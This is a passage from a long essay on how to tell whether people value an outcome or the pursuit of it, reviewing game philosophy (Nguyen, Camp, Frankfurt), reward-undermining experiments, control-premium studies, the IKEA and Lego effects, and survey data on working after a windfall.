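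This makes strivers hard to recognise. Nguyen credits Stephanie Patridge with observing that a fully absorbed striver should behave exactly like an achievement player until the game is over. Someone watching two chess players try as hard as they can to win could not tell which of them would care about the result the next day.

Evidence then has to come from what people do outside the game. Patridge's example is a professional athlete who quits while still winning because she no longer enjoys the sport. A pure achievement player could also have a reason to quit, although Nguyen says otherwise. After ten titles, she may not think an eleventh is worth another year of training. Quitting would be better evidence of striving if the athlete then took up a sport she was worse at and enjoyed it.

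### How pure the motive is

Nguyen describes an absorbed striver as having a temporary self, which cares only about winning, inside a lasting self that set it up and can shut it down. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, considers the simpler explanation that the striver only pretends to want to win.

Nguyen had already argued against the view that strivers only pretend to want to win. A con man who pretends to love a millionaire is guided by the money, so he will undermine her confidence if that makes her easier to manipulate. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears run towards more stumps, because they want the thrill of being chased. But a striver's moves, Nguyen argues, really aim at winning. Camp replies that a defender of the pretence view can accept all this and point to what the striver fails to do outside the game, such as taking the lessons.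 She thinks neither side can prove its case from the facts they agree on.

Camp herself thinks strivers do want to win. She objects instead that Nguyen separates the game too sharply from the rest of life. In her experience, even skilled and committed players pay attention to one another's feelings throughout a game, and this affects which moves attract them. She hates Monopoly partly because playing it shows her she can enjoy ruining people. She adds that when players do become completely absorbed, they may have slipped into achievement play. Many people's motives shift back and forth.

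Other critics give examples that support her. William Morgan says he lacks a "killer instinct" at racquetball, so he gives his opponent the benefit of the doubt on close serves and doesn't press too hard on weaknesses. Adrian Currie imagines guests at a party playing Bag on Your Head until a rich guest offers the winner a collection of Fabergé eggs. Everyone then becomes serious and the fun disappears. If the players had already been trying as hard as achievement players do, the prize would not have changed the mood or how they played.

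Nguyen accepts most of this. He says he claimed only that total absorption is possible, and he thinks it is common at chess tournaments and the Olympics. In more sociable games, he suggests, players *flicker*. They are absorbed in winning most of the time but now and then attend to other things. A player who notices that an opening mistake is about to ruin a beginner's evening can decide not to exploit it, then go back to playing hard.

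Nguyen also argues that concern for friends often crosses the barrier into a game, but a striver's wish to win doesn't cross back out. He can plan to ruin a friend's position on the board while fetching her a cushion for her bad back.

The reply preserves the possibility of pure striving but concedes that much everyday play is something else. This helps an observer, because Morgan's generosity over serves is visible on the court. Nguyen deals less convincingly with Camp's point about slipping, since a player who has slipped may well still want to win after the game ends. His own experience shows how hard it can be to let go of a game's goal. He used to quit the computer game *Civilization IV*, curse the wasted hours, swear to delete it, and immediately start again. His recent book *The Score* is about institutions that borrow features of games to keep people fixated on a goal (University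 of Utah, 2026). If motives shift as often as Camp thinks, any single test shows only what a person wanted on that occasion.

### Frankfurt on having something to do

The goals of games don't matter much in themselves, but people also strive for things they care about deeply. *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt, 2009) begins with the familiar picture of means and ends, which might suggest that a final end matters only because it would be good to reach it, and that the work matters only as a way to reach it.

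*Review Essay on The Reasons of Love* (Moran, 2007) explains Frankfurt's view that we need final ends partly because having them gives importance to the things we do. If we pursued every goal only for the sake of another, all our activity would be preparation, and we would "tend to lose interest in what we do". A final end is therefore useful to us even before we reach it, because it gives us something worth doing. Frankfurt concludes that useful activity also has intrinsic value, precisely because it is useful.

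*The Paradox of the End* argues that if striving towards our ends gives our lives meaning, we have a reason to try to achieve them and also a reason not to, because success would end the striving. On this view, the goal is a means to the striving, which is the real end.

When a game ends, Nguyen's strivers can always start another. Frankfurt's final ends are harder to replace, because he thinks they come from love and that we don't choose what we love. They are also hard to treat as mere excuses for activity. Nursing a sick child may give a father's days a purpose, but he is delighted when the child recovers, whatever the cause.

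Frankfurt's argument also implies that the two tests would misclassify some people. Suppose a woman carries water to her village every morning, and values the work for its own sake because people need the water. She is happy to accept a pipeline, and stops once it is running because the walk no longer helps anyone. She wouldn't walk to a dry well either. Both tests would therefore class her with the sightseer, even though the work was never merely a means for her. The formula doesn't account for her because *b* is fixed, while the value she finds in the work depends on whether anyone needs her to do it.

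Moran raises several objections to Frankfurt. Being a parent or a musician is never finished, but that needn't make it seem empty. If all useful activity has intrinsic value, it is also unclear how anyone could live the purely instrumental life Frankfurt warns against. And people can play tennis for its own sake half-heartedly, so having a final end doesn't guarantee the wholehearted commitment Frankfurt wants from it. These objections weaken Frankfurt's larger claims about what unifies a life, but not the modest claim that a goal can matter partly for what it gives us to do.

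### Whether achievement or play comes first

Philosophers disagree about what makes striving good. Ridge describes one such dispute, between Hurka and Tasioulas. It depends on a sense of "play" that doesn't require a game, as when a child frolics on a hill. A jaded professional footballer may play a game without playing in this sense.

Hurka argues that the value of play comes from the value of achievement. He thinks playing a game for its own sake is good because it means loving a difficulty that is already good.

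Tasioulas accuses Hurka of defending games "in the spirit of the work ethics". He argues that play is part of a good human life in its own right, and that overcoming a difficulty counts as an achievement only if the activity is already valuable in some other way. In games, that other value is usually play. He points to workers kicking a football around in their lunch break and a pensioner at her weekly bingo, whose games are plainly good for them but have little to do with achievement.

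Tasioulas's main example is Joe, who counts the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can in a year. Joe's rules require him to count by hand for twelve hours a day and to fast every other day. He gets ten times as far as an amateur would and feels fulfilled, but has little pleasure. Tasioulas thinks Hurka must call this an achievement, and that it is obviously not a valuable one. But he thinks Joe's skill would begin to look like a real achievement if Joe counted for fun, with other people, in his free time, for a few days a year.

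Hurka has a partial answer, because on his model of difficulty, goals count for more when they build on one another, and counting grass mostly repeats one small task. Joe's feats of memory are harder to dismiss. Ridge takes a middle position, which he calls *variable priority*. On this view, the value of play sometimes explains why success in a game is worth anything, and sometimes an independently valuable achievement makes the play better. But he thinks play can plausibly be good without any such support, while achievement arguably can't. This fits the bingo player and the tournament champion better than either simpler view.

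Nguyen questions Hurka's inference that, because the rules of games create difficulty, difficulty must be the purpose. He thinks the rules may create difficulty for the sake of an experience, such as the feeling that one's abilities exactly fit the problem. If so, harder games are not always better. Nguyen is a middling rock climber who expects to stay one, and he can have that experience on routes that a world-class climber would use as a warm-up.

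## Experiments that take away the reward

While a player is fully absorbed in a game, an observer can't tell whether they value the outcome or the pursuit, so the observer has to watch what they do afterwards. The standard way psychologists do this is the *free-choice method*. An experimenter gives people something interesting to do and pays some of them for it. Later the pay stops, and the experimenter leaves the room on a pretext. The participants can carry on with the task, read a magazine or do nothing, and the experimenter secretly times how long they spend on the task. Psychologists treat that time as a measure of intrinsic motivation.

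### Puzzles and drawings

Edward Deci devised the method for his doctoral research. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) explains that most psychologists then expected people to do more of a task while they were paid for it, and gradually return to their old level after the payment stopped. Deci suspected they would end up below that level.

In Deci's first experiment, published in 1971, 24 students worked on Soma puzzles, which involve fitting blocks together to match a pictured shape. They came for three sessions at least a day apart, and Deci timed what they did during an eight-minute break. In the second session, he offered half of them a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them that the budget had run out. He never mentioned money to the other half.

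Deci compared how much each group's puzzle time changed between the first and third sessions. The paid students did worse by 77.6 seconds, according to *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Lavorata, 2013). That is about a sixth of the break, but with 12 people in each group the result was only marginally significant. In the abstract of *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci wrote only that motivation "tended to decrease" when money was the reward.

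Deci also ran a field experiment with eight headline writers at a college newspaper. He paid one team of four writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster while the paid team barely improved, which he took as a sign that the paid team was less motivated. Speed seems a poor measure of motivation, since a writer who just wanted to finish would also work quickly. In a third experiment, he used puzzles again and gave praise instead of money. Interest declined among the other students but not among those he praised.

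Ryan and Deci later built a theory on this work, yet Ryan and colleagues say that the samples were much too small and that the paper would very likely not be published today. They also point out that students on a break during an experiment may still feel they ought to perform.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better-known study in 1973, with 69 children aged three to five at a nursery school on the Stanford campus. Some children agreed to draw in return for a "good player" certificate with a gold star and a red ribbon. Others received the certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third group received nothing. The researchers included the surprise group to separate the effect of getting a reward from the effect of working for one. Days later, they put out the drawing materials again and watched from behind a one-way mirror. The children who had drawn for a certificate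 spent 8.59% of their time drawing, compared with 16.73% for those who had received nothing. (Lavorata, who gives these figures, describes them as percentages of children, but the researchers measured time.)

The same thing seems to happen with helping. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) found that toddlers of about 20 months tried nearly 90% of the time to help an adult who had dropped something. Some then received a toy for helping, some received thanks, and some got no response. When the children came back to the laboratory, those who had received toys helped less than either other group.

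### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

By the 1990s, psychologists had run about a hundred of these experiments and disagreed about what they showed. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, combined 96 of them and concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They found that praise increased it, and that the only reduction was a "minimal negative effect" when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. In a reply to critics, they said this effect occurred only in very limited circumstances and was easy to avoid.

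Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) answered with a larger analysis of 128 studies, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments*. They measured effects by *d*, the difference between the average rewarded and unrewarded person in standard deviations. Free-choice persistence fell by 0.40 when the reward was for working on the task, by 0.36 when it was for completing it and by 0.28 when it was for doing it well. If persistence followed a bell curve, the 0.40 fall would put the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Deci and his colleagues also accused the other side of using wrong numbers and putting studies in the wrong categories. Cameron and Pierce had discarded about a fifth of the effects, according to Lavorata.

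The two sides agreed more than their language suggests. Both found that tangible rewards do harm when people expect them just for doing a task, and both found that praise helps. They disagreed about the size of the harm and about whether it extends to rewards for finishing or doing well. They also averaged over different sets of tasks. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), a further analysis from Cameron's side, separates interesting tasks from dull ones and reports that rewards increase free-choice persistence on the dull ones. This doesn't contradict Deci, because people had no interest in the dull tasks to lose. But it means that an overall average is of little use in deciding whether to pay people for a particular activity.

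In Deci's own analysis, neither praise nor unexpected prizes harmed children's motivation, but the public heard a simpler story. According to Chicago Booth, a guest on the *Oprah Winfrey Show* said in 1996 that psychologists had found "over and over again" that rewarding people makes them lose interest.

In the 1999 analysis, rewards for working on a task reduced persistence by 0.40 but people's own reports of interest by only 0.15. Some people may therefore have stopped for reasons other than liking the task less.

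In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* (2016), Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky tested one such reason, that people wanted a rest. They argue that a single decision to quit doesn't show whether someone is taking a break or has permanently lost interest, so they had online participants make 30 choices in a row. For each choice, participants could spend 30 seconds either looking for two numbers in a grid that added up to 10 or watching an entertaining advertisement. There was no bonus for the first 8 choices. For the next 10, half the participants could earn 5 cents for every problem they solved. For the last 12, nobody could earn a bonus.

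In the first study, with 77 people, those who could earn the bonus chose the maths 88% of the time while it lasted, against 61% for the others. On the first choice after the bonus ended, 53% of them chose the maths, against 72% of the others. This is the drop earlier researchers reported. But over all 12 final choices, those who had been able to earn the bonus chose the maths 66% of the time, against 65% for the others. Goswami then pooled ten studies with 1,098 participants and found the same pattern at first: people briefly chose the maths less, then chose it slightly more than before the bonus. People who had earned bonuses also reported a little more interest in the task.

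In the published version, *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017), Goswami and Urminsky argue that people who have worked hard for a bonus feel entitled to a break. They found that the dip in engagement was smaller after larger bonuses, whereas the older theories predict that larger bonuses do more damage. They also cite field studies of temporary payments, such as payments to quit smoking, that found no lasting harm.

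This is good evidence that many laboratory drops are pauses. I doubt that it accounts for all of them.

Goswami's final round lasted about six minutes, whereas Deci waited at least a day after paying his students, and the nursery children had days to recover from drawing for a certificate. Any tiredness from a few minutes of drawing would have worn off by then. Goswami's participants were also already doing paid online work, so a bonus was less likely to change how they saw the task.

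### The need to be the origin of one's actions

Deci and Ryan developed the early results into *self-determination theory*. According to this theory, people are born with three psychological needs: competence (being effective), autonomy (acting on their own initiative or values) and relatedness (connection with others). People are intrinsically motivated to do things that satisfy these needs, especially competence and autonomy.

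Rewards can affect the needs in two ways. Paying a student a dollar per puzzle makes her feel that the money, rather than she herself, controls what she does. Praise makes her feel that she is good at it. The theory therefore predicts that paying for results will reduce intrinsic motivation and that sincere praise will increase it. It also predicts that paying people just for turning up will do no harm, because it doesn't control how they spend the session. Deci confirmed the prediction about paying for attendance in 1972. The evidence on praise was less consistent, since in one of the 1972 studies it increased motivation in men but not in women.

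On this theory, a climber loves climbing because it lets her use her skill on her own initiative. She can still value climbing for itself, and not merely as a means to feeling competent. Hunger explains why people want food, but what they want is the food. Similarly, a need can explain why someone values a pursuit without being what she is after.

### When the activity and the goal merge

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose a different explanation, *means-ends fusion*. They think an activity is intrinsically motivating to the extent that a person experiences it and its goal as one thing. The connection is stronger when the activity and the goal repeatedly occur together, neither is linked to much else, they resemble each other, and the person reaches the goal soon after the activity. The person then engages more with the activity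 and feels some of the pleasure of reaching the goal while still working towards it.

Unlike in self-determination theory, intrinsic motivation in this account can involve any kind of goal. Fishbach and Woolley's *The structure of intrinsic motivation* gives the example of a gambler for whom pursuing money is part of the thrill of rolling the dice. By contrast, someone who gets vaccinated before a trip abroad may be acting out of curiosity about the world, but hardly experiences the injection as an end in itself.

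They explain the drawing study by dilution. The children had drawn to express themselves, and the certificate gave drawing a second purpose, which weakened its link with the first. If that is right, the second purpose need not be a reward. Tory Higgins and colleagues (1995) gave children a booklet that combined reading and colouring. When they removed one activity, the children became less interested in the other. In another study, young children ate fewer carrots after hearing that carrots would help them learn to count. Neither result has much to do with using rewards to control children, though the children with the booklet may just have missed the activity that was removed.

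Under fusion, a bonus can also make an activity more enjoyable. Woolley and Fishbach (2018), in *It's about time*, tested this by varying when people received the money. In one of their experiments, paid participants read the same book excerpt, but some expected a bonus immediately and others expected it in a month. Those who expected it immediately enjoyed the reading more, found it more interesting, and were more inclined to go on reading in their free time after the paid part was over. If rewards simply crowded out interest, the timing should have made little difference, or the immediate bonus should have been more distracting.

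In a further experiment, an immediate bonus increased intrinsic motivation compared with either a delayed bonus or none, so the delay had not merely annoyed people. It is harder to rule out that prompt payment put them in a good mood, which they mistook for interest in the task. Fusion theorists might answer that this is roughly what they mean, since they think the excitement of a reward spreads to the activity. But a good mood would presumably make other activities more attractive too, while fusion should mainly increase the appeal of the one people associate with the reward.

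Fishbach and Woolley say that a bonus helps when people expect to be paid and hurts when it is "one too many". That fits both the online workers and the nursery children, but their theory gives no way to tell in advance how many reasons are too many, so it would have fitted the opposite results nearly as well. Deterding et al. (2026) similarly criticize theories stated only in words, which often predict the direction of an effect but not its size. They recommend computational models. David Melnikoff and colleagues (2021) moved toward such a model with a game in which players clicked on tiles to earn a bonus. Players found the game more absorbing when clicking was more strongly associated with getting the bonus.

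### Questions without a sharp answer

If intrinsic motivation is a matter of degree, the question of whether someone values the outcome or the pursuit may often have no either/or answer. Fishbach and Woolley's clearest example is a stroll in the park. Someone who is asked why she is strolling can only say that she wants to stroll. There is no way to give her the outcome without the pursuit, so in the formula for the climbers, only the total of *a*, *b* and *c* is meaningful, not their separate values.

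Most activities are only partly like this. An employee may be absorbed in writing a report and also need her salary. While writing, she may have no view about how much she would care if the finished report appeared on her desk. If someone then offers her the finished report, her answer may depend on how recently she was enjoying the work, or on whether the offer makes her think of the report as separate from the writing.

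But even when a pursuit and its outcome are fused in someone's mind, it may be possible to get the outcome without the pursuit. The people who enjoyed reading for an immediate bonus would probably have taken the money without reading anything. A climber can feel at one with the mountain and still regularly take the cable car instead. Fusion theorists would call the readers and the climber intrinsically motivated, and they may be right about how the activity feels, but none of these people need think that the pursuit has final value. The theory therefore blurs the line between valuing an outcome and valuing its pursuit for fewer activities than it first seems to. It applies best where a person has never had to consider the two separately.

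### Staying to finish

The free-choice method has a more basic limitation in showing whether people value an outcome or the pursuit of it. After the pay stops, a student can still solve the puzzle. If she keeps working on it, she may love the work, or she may want to see the shape completed.

Suppose four students differ in the same way as the four climbers, and each values a solved puzzle at 10 and a magazine at 4. All four will keep working on the puzzle. The method shows that they have some motive other than money, but not which one. The undermining effect is ambiguous in the same way. If payment makes students stop sooner, it may have reduced their pleasure in fitting the blocks together or their wish to see the shape finished.

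Fishbach and Woolley describe people who stay behind as "trying to finish what they have started" or perhaps as wanting to do a bit more of the task, and count both as intrinsic motivation. In some of their own experiments, they measured whether people wanted to read to the end of a story or find the last difference between two pictures. Someone who stays to find out how a story ends might be just as happy to hear the ending from a friend.

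Starting the timer at the last difference is especially problematic because the wish to finish is likely to be strongest then. Touré-Tillery and Fishbach (2017), in *Three sources of motivation*, review evidence that people try harder as they get closer to a goal, because each step covers a larger share of the remaining distance. With 25 items on a shopping list, finding the 22nd covers a quarter of what is left, and finding the 25th covers all of it.

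People may also persist to protect their opinion of themselves. Touré-Tillery and Fishbach treat this as a third source of motivation, alongside the outcome and the process. *Ego-involved persistence* (1991) reports a relevant experiment.

 

In *Ego-involved persistence*, some participants' self-esteem depended on how they did at a task, while others were interested in the task itself. After positive feedback, the first group spent less of the free-choice period on the task than the second, as one would expect if they had been working for reassurance and the feedback had provided it.

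Persistence can be misleading evidence of what people value, because someone who keeps going out of enjoyment may still care more about the outcome. Woolley and Fishbach asked people in January about their New Year's resolutions and checked on them two months later. How much people enjoyed pursuing a resolution predicted whether they had kept it, but how important they thought it was did not. Woolley et al. (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, also found that increasing intrinsic motivation made American adults more likely to stick to their goals. Yet people usually make resolutions for the results. A man who took up running to lower his blood pressure may keep going because he likes the route, but may still prefer a pill that lowered it just as well.

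Some researchers time how long people work on a puzzle that has no solution. The participants don't know that they can't succeed, so people who value only the outcome may keep working too, just as climbers who care only about reaching a summit may keep climbing if nobody has told them it's closed.

A few changes would make the method more informative. The experimenter could complete the half-built shape before leaving the room and see whether the student starts another. Someone who only wanted that shape finished could pick up a magazine, while someone who enjoys the work would reach for more blocks. An achiever might also start another shape so that she had solved one herself, so the experimenter would also need to offer puzzles that students knew they were unlikely to solve. With the toddlers, another adult could pick up the dropped object first. The experimenter could offer the nursery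 children a finished picture and see whether they still wanted to draw. Economists have come closer to making such an offer by letting people pay to keep control of a decision.

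## Experiments that put a price on doing it oneself

A manager may never delegate because she likes making decisions or because she expects her staff to make bad ones, and her refusal alone doesn't show which. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised an experiment that separates the two reasons and measures in money how much people value making the decision themselves.

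### Paying to decide

The experiment pairs a principal with an agent. The principal starts with the right to choose between two projects. Whoever ends up with that right picks a project and pays for effort, and more effort makes the project more likely to succeed. Both people earn something from either project, but one suits the principal better and the other suits the agent better.

The principal first says which project and how much effort she will choose if she keeps the right to decide. Her answer amounts to a lottery with known chances. She then names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, who chooses his effort without seeing her answer. If he chooses at least that much, he makes the decision, and otherwise she does. She does best to name her true minimum, because with a higher number she would sometimes keep the right when she would rather delegate, and with a lower one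 she would sometimes lose it when she would rather keep it. She should therefore be indifferent between keeping the right and delegating when the agent's effort exactly equals her minimum. The agent's decision at that level of effort amounts to a second lottery.

Later she sees both lotteries again, with the same payoffs for herself and the other person, but nobody has a decision to make. She states the smallest guaranteed sum she would accept instead of each lottery. If she cares only about results, the two sums should match.

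Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the right gave her a 60% chance of 160 points and otherwise 60, while delegating at her stated minimum gave her an 80% chance of 160 and otherwise 60. The lotteries are worth 120 and 140 points on average. If she values them at those averages, she would not give up a lottery worth 120 for one worth less than 140, so the right to decide was worth 20 points to her, or 16.7% of the value of what she kept. That is also the average premium Bartling and colleagues found. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter repeated the experiment in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* (2023) and got very similar results. They also found that teams valued the right as much as individuals did on average, though teams that argued among themselves seemed to value it more.

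Overconfidence can't easily explain this premium, because the chance of success depends on how much effort someone pays for, not on skill. Dislike of risk can't easily explain it either, since it should affect both stages of the experiment. Confusion is a more serious worry, because a principal who can't work out her true minimum and names a high number to be safe will seem to have paid for control.

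### Betting on oneself

Skill matters in most things people want to do themselves, so overconfidence is harder to rule out outside the laboratory. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) addressed this by measuring people's beliefs. Participants looked briefly at some logic questions and estimated their chance of answering each one correctly, then did the same for an anonymous partner answering questions from a different quiz. They learned only afterwards that they would repeatedly choose whether to stake $20 on one of their own answers or one of their partner's.

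People with accurate beliefs who wanted only the money would have bet on themselves in half of their choices. Given what participants believed, betting on themselves in 56.4% of choices would have maximized their expected earnings, but they did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 6.4 percentage points of the excess, and a preference for control accounts for the other 8.5. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

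In Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 working paper, people bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices when the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, against a predicted 53.8%. When the gap was more than twenty points, almost everyone chose the bet with the higher expected payoff. So people wanted control but would not pay much for it, and the most common individual premium was zero.

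People bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices when they could see their own estimates, and in 64.9% in a separate group who saw the questions but made no estimates. Owens and colleagues suggest that seeing their estimates made people reluctant to choose something so obviously costly. But the group that made no estimates may have been more overconfident, in which case some of the higher figure doesn't reflect a preference for control.

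A different error works in the opposite direction. To reward honest estimates, Owens and colleagues sometimes paid participants according to their quiz answer and sometimes according to a random draw, and a higher estimate made the quiz answer more likely to count. Someone who likes relying on her own ability therefore has a reason to exaggerate. In *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022) found that people reported beliefs 18% higher than their true ones under this method. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 50% chance of answering correctly but reports 59%, and she gives her partner a 55% chance. If she bets on herself, she seems to be maximising her money, although she has given up a dollar on average. Benoît and colleagues attribute 68% of what researchers would normally measure as overconfidence to motives other than money. They also found that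 people wanted control only when betting that they would do well, and disliked betting that they would do badly. People therefore seem to want responsibility for a success more than control in general.

### Choosing between equals

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), removed beliefs about skill altogether. Each person first made ten choices between two lotteries, while the researchers adjusted one prize to estimate the point at which the person didn't mind which lottery they got. The researchers then asked what the person would pay to choose between those two lotteries instead of letting a stranger choose. Since both lotteries were equally good to that person, choosing could not get them a better one.

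Of the 1,422 people in the online experiments, 53.8% would pay to make the decision themselves, 27.1% would pay to have someone else make it, and 19.1% wouldn't pay for either. The average price was 5% of the decision's expected value. It was about the same among the people whose earlier choices had been most consistent, so careless answers don't explain it.

The average halved when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger's decision. Some people were apparently paying to keep another person from deciding for them, rather than for the enjoyment of deciding. Others may want to be the author of what happens to them. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* points out that people often reject algorithms that predict far better than they do, unless they can adjust the result slightly. The adjustment gives them little control, but it may be enough to make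 the prediction feel like theirs.

In all these experiments, participants are offered the result and give a price instead of a yes or no. In the formula for the climbers, the most someone should pay to act for herself is *b* + *c*, which is 0 for the sightseer, 5 for the mixed climber, and 10 for both the striver and the achiever. An observer still can't tell the last two apart by price, but can identify the mixed climber even when effort makes her choose the cable car. If the effort again reduces the value of climbing by 6, she would climb for a payment of just over 1, while the sightseer would need more than 6. The observer would have to know how tiring each of them finds the climb, because a sightseer who hardly notices the effort would also climb for a small payment.

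Deciding is also only part of most pursuits. Picking a lottery is quick and takes no skill. A climber might pay a guide to choose the route because she would rather concentrate on her footwork. In these experiments, she would look like someone who doesn't care about doing things herself.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave people a choice of AI help in bargaining with others. It reports that 44% preferred an adviser, which left the decisions to them, and only 19% preferred a delegate that bargained for them, although the delegate produced the largest gains. Many of those who preferred the adviser said they wanted to stay in control. The paper calls this a control premium, but some participants who turned the AI down said they didn't trust it. Someone who expects a delegate to bargain badly doesn't think she is giving anything up by refusing it. The researchers would need to ask about those expectations,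 as Owens and colleagues did, before they could measure how much people would give up to keep control.

### Working for what is free

Many species will work for food even when identical food is freely available, which biologists call contrafreeloading. This is more surprising than a preference for control, since people and animals usually avoid effort. In a 1963 experiment by Glen Jensen, rats that had learned to press a bar for pellets kept pressing it for some of their food even with a dish of free pellets in the cage. The more rewarded presses a rat had made in training, the more it preferred the bar.

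A dish of free food gives a rat the result with almost no work, so a rat that leaves the dish to work for food seems to want more than the food. But the effect of training suggests that habit was partly responsible. A rat may also gain by checking that a second source of food still works, and a laboratory cage offers little else to do. According to a review described by Neuroscience News, people also prefer doing something to doing nothing, and busy people are happier than idle ones even when they have been forced to be busy. An experiment testing whether an animal or a person values a particular kind of work should therefore provide something else to do.

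*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collects many findings of this sort. The paradox is that people tend to avoid effort but sometimes value something more because it takes effort. For example, people give more to a cancer charity when they will have to run five miles for it than when they will attend a picnic. But they are less likely to sign up for the run if an easy way to raise money for the same cause is plainly available, because the effort then "feels meaningless", according to Inzlicht and colleagues.

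This is some evidence that offering people the result can change what they value. If the runners are typical, someone who loved the climb could look like a sightseer once the cable car opens, even though they weren't one before.

### Valuing the effort or what it produces

Inzlicht and colleagues distinguish two ways in which effort could add value, and write both as changes to one equation:

expected value of effort = (chance of each outcome × its value, added up) + value of the effort itself

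In the first version, effort raises the value of an outcome from *V* to *V* + *w* × *E* × *V*, where *E* is the effort and *w* is how much weight the person gives it. In the second version, effort has its own reward, which the person gets whether or not she succeeds. The bonus in the first version corresponds to *c* in the climbers' formula, and the reward in the second corresponds to *b*.

The two versions give different results when success is unlikely. Suppose success is worth 10, effort is 5 and its unpleasantness is 4, and *w* is 0.1. The bonus in the first version is then 5. Suppose the reward in the second version is also 5. When success is certain, both versions give 10 + 5 − 4 = 11. When the chance of success is one in ten, the first gives 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and the second gives 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. With these numbers, only a person described by the second version would attempt a task that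 will probably fail.

Few of the studies they review vary the chances in this way. They conclude that the evidence is stronger for the first version than for the second, and most of it concerns how people feel about something after working for it. They call mountaineers' accounts of valuing hardship anecdotal. Some of the animal evidence is also shaky. An abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club reports six failed attempts to repeat a well-known finding that pigeons prefer signals they have worked harder to reach.

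### Teaching people to seek effort

If effort often leads to rewards, people may come to like the effort. Psychologists call this *learned industriousness*. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tested it in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), a laboratory experiment in which 121 people did memory tasks of varying difficulty. They rewarded one group for effort and a comparison group regardless of effort. According to *The pleasure of effort*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, the rewards for effort depended on cardiovascular signs of exertion, so someone who tried hard and got the answer wrong could still earn more.

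Everyone then chose the difficulty of a set of maths problems, knowing that they could earn no more money. Those whose effort had earned rewards chose harder problems. Clay and colleagues found the same in five online experiments with 1,457 people.

This result is compatible with the experiments in which payment reduced interest in puzzles and drawing. Those experiments compared people who received a reward with people who didn't, whereas Clay and colleagues compared two groups who both received rewards. Payment could lower everyone's interest in a task and still make people who earned it through effort choose a harder task next time.

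Later evidence is weaker. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, examined by Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, found only limited evidence that people kept choosing harder tasks once the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that the preference carried over to other tasks. The effect may be real but small, or it may depend on how closely the second task resembles the first.

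Like the free-choice method, this design takes away the money but neither offers nor blocks the result, so it can't separate strivers from achievers. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers admired effort and tried to please them.

### Boxes, Lego and lost work

Two studies show how much the value of work can depend on what becomes of the product. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had some people assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. On average, the builders bid $0.78 to keep theirs and the others bid $0.48. In another experiment, everyone started to build a box, but the researchers stopped half of them just before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, compared with $0.59 for those who were stopped.

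Anyone would value an unfinished box less, so that comparison alone proves little. A Lego experiment is more persuasive. Some people built a model and kept it intact until the bidding, some received a finished model, and some built one and then took it apart. Only the first group bid extra, even though those who took their models apart had done the same building and had the same bricks.

The ready-made model offers the result without the work, and dismantling a finished model comes close to blocking the result. The bids fit a positive *c*, since the labour added value only when its product survived. But people were bidding on an object after the work was over, and a man may be fond of a bookcase he built and still wish the shop had delivered it assembled. The study therefore can't tell an achiever from a sightseer who has become attached to what he built. It also can't identify a striver,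 because she would have had what she wanted before the bidding began.

In *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008), Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Drazen Prelec paid people $2.00 to build a small Lego figure, $1.89 for a second, and 11 cents less for each one after that, until the person wanted to stop. For half the participants, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the others, the experimenter took each figure apart while the person was building the next one. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2. The second group therefore stopped when the pay per figure was about 37 cents higher, which is roughly the extra pay needed to make up for seeing the work undone.

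Dismantling differs from closing the summit because the figures were complete for a minute or two, so someone who cared only about having built them lost nothing. A pure striver should not have minded either, and someone who came for the money had no reason to stop early. The people who stopped sooner must have wanted something else, perhaps for the figures to last or for somebody to care about them. Another experiment in the paper supports the second possibility. People searched sheets of random letters for pairs, again for falling pay, and nobody had any use for the sheets. They completed about 9 sheets when the experimenter looked each one over, but 6.8 when he put each on a pile without looking, nearly as few as the 6.3 they completed when he shredded them.

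Ariely said in a later talk that among people whose figures stayed on the desk, those who liked Lego more built more, but among those who watched their figures being taken apart, liking Lego made no difference to how much they built. So taking away the outcome seems to have taken away much of the pleasure of the pursuit. He also said that people who only heard the experiment described predicted that the two groups would differ by about one figure.

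## Questionnaires and surveys

The people who misjudged the Lego experiment were guessing about strangers. People presumably know more about themselves, so researchers could ask them what they value. Asking is also much cheaper than running an experiment, and it lets researchers pose hypothetical offers they could never afford to make, such as enough money to retire on.

### Working after a lottery win

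Since 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked Americans whether they would go on working if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. In 2024, 872 people (about 65%) said they would continue and 461 said they would stop, according to the counts in GSS's *richwork*.

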